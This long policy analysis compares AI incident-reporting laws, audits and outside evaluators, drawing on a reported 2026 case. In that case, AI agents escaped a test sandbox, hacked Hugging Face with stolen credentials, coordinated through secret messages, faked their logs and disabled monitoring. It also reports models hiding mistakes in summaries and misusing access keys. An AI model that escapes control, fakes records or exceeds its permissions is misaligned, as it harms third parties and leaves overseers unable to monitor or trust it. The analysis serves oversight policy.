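California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours from when the developer forms a reasonable belief. In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

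New York nearly adopted California's version. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators negotiated the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test.

The event that starts the reporting period may matter more than the length of the period. If a company has good reason to suspect an incident on day 5 but confirms it only on day 40, New York would require a report by day 8. California would require one by day 55, if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. Of the 47 days between these deadlines, 35 come from the different starting points and 12 from the different number of days allowed.

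The EU code gives developers 2 days to report harm to critical infrastructure, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

The required contents differ even more than the deadlines. A state report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether the event involved internal use. A developer could comply with one paragraph, and sending more information later is optional.

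Under the EU code, the first report must also describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, and recommend what the authorities should do. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report analysing the root cause is due within 60 days of the resolution. An official trying to prevent a repeat would learn far more from these reports than from a Californian one.

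### Near misses in aviation

Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they learned how dangerous it is not to. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

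The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots, controllers and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, now roughly 100,000 a year. NASA runs the system because NASA can't punish anyone. Its staff remove names and send out alerts about hazards that need attention. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does punish pilots, generally can't use these reports as evidence against them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

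American aircraft operators must report some near misses. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of events such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if the plane lands safely. Nobody has to show that the event materially increased the risk of a disaster. The list of reportable events is concrete enough for an operator to know at once whether it must report.

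The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, and must include data on them only when the data seem connected to a serious incident that did occur. A similar rule for airlines would have let United wait until after the crash to report its crew's near miss.

Lawmakers would have to adapt the aviation system for AI. Investigators have studied plane crashes for a century and know which failures tend to precede them, but nobody knows which strange behaviour by an AI agent precedes a disaster. Thousands of pilots can report independently of their employers, whereas a frontier developer decides what to tell the state unless a whistleblower comes forward. These differences make it harder to list the events that developers must report, but they also make early reports more valuable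 because regulators have little other evidence.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and two flaws in its software for processing datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

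| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July 9–13 | The agents carry out about 17,600 actions in the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent has broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | A California official testifies that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold |
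| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the figures for July 9–13 come from Hugging Face's later reconstruction. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests.

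The early accounts were less accurate than the later ones. In its first notice, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On July 21, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including its released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. On August 26, it said an internal research model with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. Accounts normally change like this during an investigation, which is a good reason to require later reports as well as a fast first one.

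The scale of the attack also emerged late. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from a late August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed. The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, so it left out the irregular activity in May.

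### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The first three kinds of incident in SB 53's definition are easy to rule out. The attack injured nobody, the published accounts mention no theft of OpenAI's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, therefore examines only the fourth kind, deception of the developer. It finds the duty to report unclear, since the duty applies only if five conditions all hold.

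The definition of a frontier model depends on how much computing power went into training, so both GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's unreleased model can qualify. The dispute has not depended on this point.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An agent can use every available means to solve a task without deceiving anyone. A month later, the investigators' report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which was much worse for OpenAI on this point.

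**To subvert controls or monitoring.** Breaking out of a test environment clearly subverts a control, but the agents did that by exploiting a software flaw, which is not the same as deception. The faked logs fit this condition better, since a developer uses logs to monitor its agents. OpenAI could argue that the agents' goal was to get the test answers, and that evading the monitors was incidental. That argument seems weak, because a model can subvert monitoring as a means to some other goal.

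SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. KQED interpreted the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test, ExploitGym, was supposed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not faked logs or an attack on a real company. Another test KQED describes fits the exclusion better. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and send back a message, which it did. It then found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for, so even in that test the exclusion might cover only part of what happened.

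Arnold and Llerena consider "a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition. The attack did little financial damage and was far less serious than one that kills 50 people. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, so "materially" has to mean more than a slight increase.

The opposing case is reasonable. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as routes to catastrophe. Only the scale of the harm fell short of a catastrophe. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. A regulator needs to hear about a newly revealed risk as much as an increased one, so the case would still stand if OpenAI replied that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it.

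Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before OpenAI gave its fuller account, and before the investigators published their findings about the logs. Those later facts strengthen the case that the attack had to be reported, though it might still not meet the final condition. A spokesperson for Snow's office said more generally that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

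Whichever interpretation is correct, this is a poor trigger for a report. A company has 15 days to decide whether it must report, but the most important fact about deception came out more than a month after the attack. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reporting is meant to produce such information, so the law shouldn't require that information before anyone files a report. A company that interprets an unclear definition in its own favour also risks little if the state's emergency office agrees with it.

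The EU code is easier to apply. Its five-day category includes a cyberattack on another company, and its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including before release. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that access to five datasets was not a "serious" breach, because the agents also stole credentials and ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

It's less clear that OpenAI broke the commitment. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a blog post, but the five-day deadline runs from when OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement. KQED reports that OpenAI made the connection only days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. If it did so on July 16 or later, the deadline fell on July 21 or later. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but didn't name the AI Office. The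 European Commission could not have enforced the rules in July anyway, because its powers began on August 2, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025).

The reporting deadlines would not necessarily have produced an earlier warning about this attack. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on July 21, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 24, the EU's five-day deadline on July 26 and California's 15-day deadline on August 5. The public knew before all three dates because the victim was an AI company that could detect the attack and was willing to announce it. A small hospital or a foreign government agency might not have detected the attack, or might have kept it quiet.

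### What else came out

KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases of models escaping their containment, and warned that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and others was little evidence that their models had not escaped. The warning was justified, as Mission Local reported that by early September Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened.

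Third parties disclosed two OpenAI incidents before the company did. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Reuters revealed this in early September and reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of Ruby code packages, only after third parties had reported it.

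OpenAI released six more cases on September 16. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered several of them.

| Developer and event | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | July 9–13, 2026 | July 16 (OpenAI's role on July 21) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | IBTimes UK |
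| OpenAI: an unreleased model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub | Before July 20, 2026 | July 20 | OpenAI | KQED |
| OpenAI: agents take over a German wiki | May 2026 | Early September | Reuters | Mission Local; The Next Web |
| OpenAI: agents intrude into RubyGems | 2026, exact date unclear | By September 16 | Third parties | CNA |
| OpenAI: a model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | September 16, 2026 | OpenAI | The Indian Express |
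| OpenAI: an agent puts files on the public internet to share them with other agents | April 2026 | September 16 | OpenAI | The Indian Express |
| OpenAI: a model uses an exposed access key without permission, then invents data | Discovered May 25, 2026 | September 16 | OpenAI | Financial Express |
| OpenAI: models hide their mistakes in task summaries | Discovered July 9, 2026 | September 16 | OpenAI | Financial Express |
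| OpenAI: a model inserts unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries | Discovered August 9, 2026 | September 16 | OpenAI | Financial Express |
| Anthropic: models gain access to other organisations' systems | Months before disclosure | By early September 2026 | Anthropic | Mission Local; The Indian Express |
| Meta: models gain access to other organisations' systems | Months before disclosure | By early September 2026 | Meta | Mission Local; The Indian Express |
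| Google | No similar event disclosed by late July 2026 | – | – | KQED |

OpenAI published the access key case after 114 days, the hidden mistakes case after 69 and the unrelated instructions case after 38. Some of the delay came before discovery. The Indian Express reports that an upload made to support a citation took place in October 2025, and Financial Express says that what seems to be the same case was discovered on May 25. If they are the same case, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part of the delay.

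OpenAI said it had not disclosed the German wiki because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This is plausible as a description of its procedures, since a breach of another company's servers was handled by people who follow a standard security plan, while odd behaviour by agents looked more like a research finding. The Next Web points out that the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into the EU code's categories either. SB 53 would have required a report only if the posts had involved deceiving OpenAI in a way that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk.

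Yet knowing about the wiki incident would have been useful to a regulator. It happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and in both cases large numbers of agents used an unauthorised shared message board. An official who read about thousands of strange posts in May might well have asked how the agents had reached the internet.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it will choose, investigate and disclose such cases. Previously, it had occasionally published several examples together. Now any employee can flag a possible incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it.

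The staff put each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days (about 8 calendar days) and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve (about 16). Its September cases took 38 to 114 days. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

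OpenAI told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The framework's firmest targets thus apply to the simplest cases, unlike the EU code, which sets its shortest deadlines for some of the gravest harms. OpenAI has a decent reason for its approach, since a hasty public report could reveal a flaw that another company hasn't fixed yet. But that doesn't apply to a confidential notice to a regulator. A good system would require that notice within days and allow the public account to follow.

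A more basic weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish and whether it has met its own targets. The company warned that the first six reports were not a full list, did not reflect the range or severity of incidents the framework covers, and did not show how often its models misbehave. It has promised to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria, and to propose ways of reporting incidents to the US government.

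OpenAI's framework is still broader than any of the state laws. It defines misalignment as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, even if nobody is hurt. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that the company also said it would lean towards disclosure when the significance of a case is uncertain. Under SB 53, such uncertainty is a reason not to report the case.

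### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about this. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

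The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Bonta therefore doesn't need to prove that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting duty. The public nuisance claim also lets him challenge the testing itself, whereas a reporting claim could establish only that OpenAI should have told the state about it.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by the time of the suit, although it had told investigators of more than 80. If the two figures count the same sort of event, the public had heard of about a third. They may not, because the total depends heavily on how someone groups the agents' actions. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved about 700 agents but counts as one incident. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes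 the larger figure as the number of times OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean the agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

Other alleged incidents involve the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The complaint also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an unreleased model left its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before people intervened. In August, OpenAI had described a system that would stop a process if staff couldn't clear an alert within 30 minutes. If the allegation is correct, that system either failed or did not cover this run.

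Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* mentions another episode directly relevant to SB 53. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer than the Hugging Face attack to the act's fourth kind of incident, because it involved ordinary internal deployment and the monitoring itself. The remaining questions are whether the agents used deception and how much the episode increased catastrophic risk.

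OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created the disclosure framework. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office.

The two sides disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relays a CyberScoop report. If so, even an attorney general with a subpoena had trouble getting details that a fuller reporting duty might have required OpenAI to disclose routinely.

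Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every consumer who saw a misleading statement. The injunction is probably the greater threat to a company of OpenAI's size, because a judge could order it to change how it tests its models.

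### What a lower threshold would change

Arnold and Llerena would require a report of any event likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas like biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be sufficient for a report, but not necessary. California has since moved in the same direction, with recommendations in November that include a 48-hour deadline.

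In 2026, incident reporting would probably have helped most before the attack. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May. Even if it did so on May 31, a 15-day reporting deadline would have required a report by June 15, or 24 days before the attack began on July 9. A 72-hour deadline would have required one by June 3, or 36 days before the attack.

It is harder to say whether the warning would have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff had the information, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks the company carried on as usual. A state official with a one-paragraph summary might not have understood the danger any better. But a duty to report would have forced someone at OpenAI to decide whether the activity was serious and left a record of the decision. If the state had passed on an anonymous alert, as NASA does for airlines, other developers could have checked their own test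 environments. That could have mattered, since Anthropic and Meta turned out to have had similar incidents.

For the attack itself, a lower threshold would mainly have improved the content of the reports. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what the agents' instructions were, how OpenAI detected the attack, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Answering the last question would have meant mentioning the activity in May, which the investigators later left out of their review.

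The obvious drawback is more reports. Figures that companies have disclosed or that California alleges allow a rough estimate of how many. The 80 incidents can serve as the figure for one developer in one year. Based on the safety review rates that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, people at each company examine roughly 2,500 cases a year. Anthropic's monitors raise about 5 million flags a year.

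| What a developer would have to report | Reports a year from one developer | Reports a year from five developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every loss of control, with or without harm | 80 | 400 |
| Every case that monitors pass to a person | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Every flag that monitors raise | 5 million | 25 million |

If an analyst spent two working days on each loss of control, 400 reports would occupy about four people for a year. Spending an hour on each of 12,500 human-reviewed cases would occupy about seven. A large state could afford either, though it might struggle to find people with the right skills. Nobody could read 25 million flags, and most would be worthless. The numbers will grow as companies run more agents, so a threshold that is manageable now may need to change. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to adjust it without a new law.

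They would also keep most reports short. A developer could send a simple notice while it deals with an incident, then a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. Developers could report minor events in periodic batches. This would give the state early warning of serious incidents without requiring engineers to write a root-cause analysis during an attack.

A lower threshold could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, just as a duty to disclose test results could discourage testing. Bonta's suit uses OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 incidents and its October report on disabled monitoring as evidence against the company, which could lead other developers' lawyers to conclude that it's safer not to count incidents.

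The aviation rule is a promising compromise between full liability and immunity. The regulator usually can't use a pilot's report as evidence, but it can still act on what it learns from radar or witnesses. A similar rule for AI would bar the state from using an incident report in court but let it sue over anything it could prove from the victim's records or its own investigation. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim's records would have provided ample evidence.

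## How disclosures are checked

A company that reports on itself can leave things out, report late, or choose the measure that makes it look best, without saying anything false. SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't help much, because someone has to know the missing facts before they can call a statement misleading.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group expected enforcement to reach only fairly egregious cases. Another problem is that publishing less can make a company safer from complaints. The Midas Project could bring its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published the awkward details in its own system card.

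### Whistleblowers

Employees already have the access that an outside checker has to negotiate for. They can also report things no outsider would think to ask about, including deliberate concealment.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the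 reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

The definition leaves out most of the staff. An engineer who maintains the training computers might notice that agents have switched off their monitoring, but probably has no formal responsibility for risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, so the engineer could safely report a violation of SB 53. But it doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, and SB 53 forbids so little that many of the most worrying developments would be legal.

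The protections also exclude contractors and former employees. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. Former staff can be especially useful because people who resign over safety no longer depend on the company for a salary, though they may still depend on it for their shares. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped this condition. CalMatters, which covers California's government, reported that a panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the protections be extended to contractors and former employees.

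Even with wider whistleblower protection, someone has to see a problem to report it. As AI agents take over more of the work inside AI companies, fewer people will witness any given part of it. The attorney general would also still need someone able to investigate a tip.

### Audits

An audit, unlike a tip, can take place on a schedule, even if no one suspects a problem. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

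An auditor with the right records can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, whether the published results match the raw ones, and whether staff followed the safety framework. The auditor also has to choose which records to examine. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions under its framework in a year and broke the framework in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one breach, and one who examines 60 has an 84% chance. If the company selects the decisions, it could leave out all five breaches, and the auditor would have no chance of finding one.

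Reviewers who see only a finished document can find bad arguments, but they may miss facts that the company omitted. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticized the staff survey, citing its own earlier research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other work with the company. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

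Yearly audits are also slow. If a problem arises just after one audit, the next may be almost a year away, and models can improve a great deal in that time. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, only two months before OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. Annual audits seem better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as whether a company has a working procedure for escalating alerts, than to checking the abilities of its newest model.

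California has started with the auditors. AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems or their developers. CalMatters reports that Newsom has sped up the implementation of laws to create a registry and set standards for auditors. A registry identifies auditors but does little to establish that they are any good. Newsom's panel therefore recommended that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. It also recommended mandatory independent tests of AI models.

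As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified its model. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months instead of visiting once a year. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In an essay that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI has promised something similar.

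Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

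Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Evaluators in that tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so the company can still block publication of SecureBio's findings on weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

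Evaluators with close access can test whether a safeguard works, in addition to confirming that it exists. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. An auditor working from documents might have recorded only that each company had a monitoring system.

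Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside the largest American banks. The AI arrangement is weaker than this comparison suggests. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas METR works under an agreement with a company that invited it in.

Even examiners with legal powers can miss serious problems. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the trades out of its regular reports, and that its main regulator hadn't noticed the omission. Evaluators embedded in an AI company can likewise miss a project that nobody mentions to them, or examine a model other than the one that causes harm. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 13 days before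 the attack on Hugging Face began, but OpenAI later attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

Outside evaluators also create a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, someone trying to steal a developer's secrets might find a small nonprofit easier to attack than the developer, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators can take away.

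### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most thorough outside check of a frontier developer so far. It was separate from the embedded arrangement. METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the evidence it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency, computing power in each area, headcount, staff surveys, spending on agents and internal documents about autonomous research. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data that it considered too sensitive.

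METR first compared the growth of benchmark scores before and after October 2025, then looked for the cause of the difference. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, which made AI assistance a likelier explanation. Staff surveys and interviews were consistent with that explanation.

| Question | METR's answer | What the public can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
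| Has progress accelerated? | Yes, to about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Benchmark estimates |
| Is AI the cause? | Probably of most of the current acceleration, but other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 | Summaries of surveys and interviews |
| Will something slow it down? | METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident | The conclusion, without the redacted analysis |
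| How much computing power goes to safety? | No answer, because the planned check was dropped | Anthropic's own figures |

The survey evidence is the weakest part of the case. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system. METR acknowledged that these self-reports, like those it had criticised in May, were hard to interpret.

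The benchmark comparison is reliable only if growth in the earlier period was normal. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year in that period and now rise by 19. The ratio is 1.9, but if a normal rate would have been 13 points, the real acceleration is only about 1.5. METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

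Access changed what informed people believed. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The assessment also let outsiders test one of Anthropic's commitments. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had said only that it might soon do so.

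Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on hidden evidence, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could discuss. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

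Such heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on METR's earlier work with four companies' internal models, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The difference is probably due to the subject, because evidence that an agent might misbehave is of limited use to a competitor, while evidence of what makes research faster could be very valuable.

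Anthropic's agreement with its embedded evaluators might have produced a fuller public report, because it limits redactions to set categories. One of these is model architecture, and a company could try to stretch that category to cover anything that makes training faster. METR's right to object publicly would then be very important.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, but that companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't seem to be short of money. Anthropic says evaluators must be independent of the developer, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that owning the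 developer's shares or taking its funding, for example, would disqualify an evaluator.

These rules deal with money, but METR also needs developers' permission to study unreleased models. In October, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would want to keep working with them. METR has still criticised Anthropic publicly, most recently for understating the acceleration in its August report. Outsiders can't tell whether the pressure has softened METR's other criticisms. A newer evaluator with one client would probably find the pressure harder to resist.

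There is good experimental evidence from another field that the choice of auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

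Newsom's panel suggested that California consider a similar change, with state officials assigning evaluations to auditors. It also proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, so the companies would apparently still pay for the work. Gujarat's approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, while METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors, and few organisations can currently do this work. Repeated checks may be easier to adopt. A second evaluator could rerun a small sample of the first one's tests, and the first would know in advance that this might happen.

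Because experts are scarce, the same people move between companies, government and the groups that advise on oversight. The Carnegie report on which Ziosi worked discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar had also helped to lead the California Report. These moves don't show that their advice was biased. But auditors who hope to work for a developer later have a reason to be lenient with it now, and fee rules would not remove that reason. A waiting period before auditors could join a company they had examined might help, though it would also make auditing a less attractive job.

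### Is it too early to require audits?

ARI bases its case for mandatory verification partly on the California Report, which called independent verification "necessary to validate industry claims". SB 53 took up that report's recommendations on transparency, but the final version does not require audits.

The main argument against requiring thorough audits now is that nobody yet knows what a good one would involve. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to develop. Even the bias audits required for some hiring tools in New York City use a set formula to compare how often different groups are selected. No comparable formula exists for deciding whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. If the law required thorough audits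 immediately, developers might buy a standard checklist audit from whoever offered one, and the public might mistake the resulting certificate for evidence of safety.

Capacity is a problem too. If five developers each needed one 11-week assessment a year, a single team would need 55 weeks to do them all, and each assessment would cover only one question.

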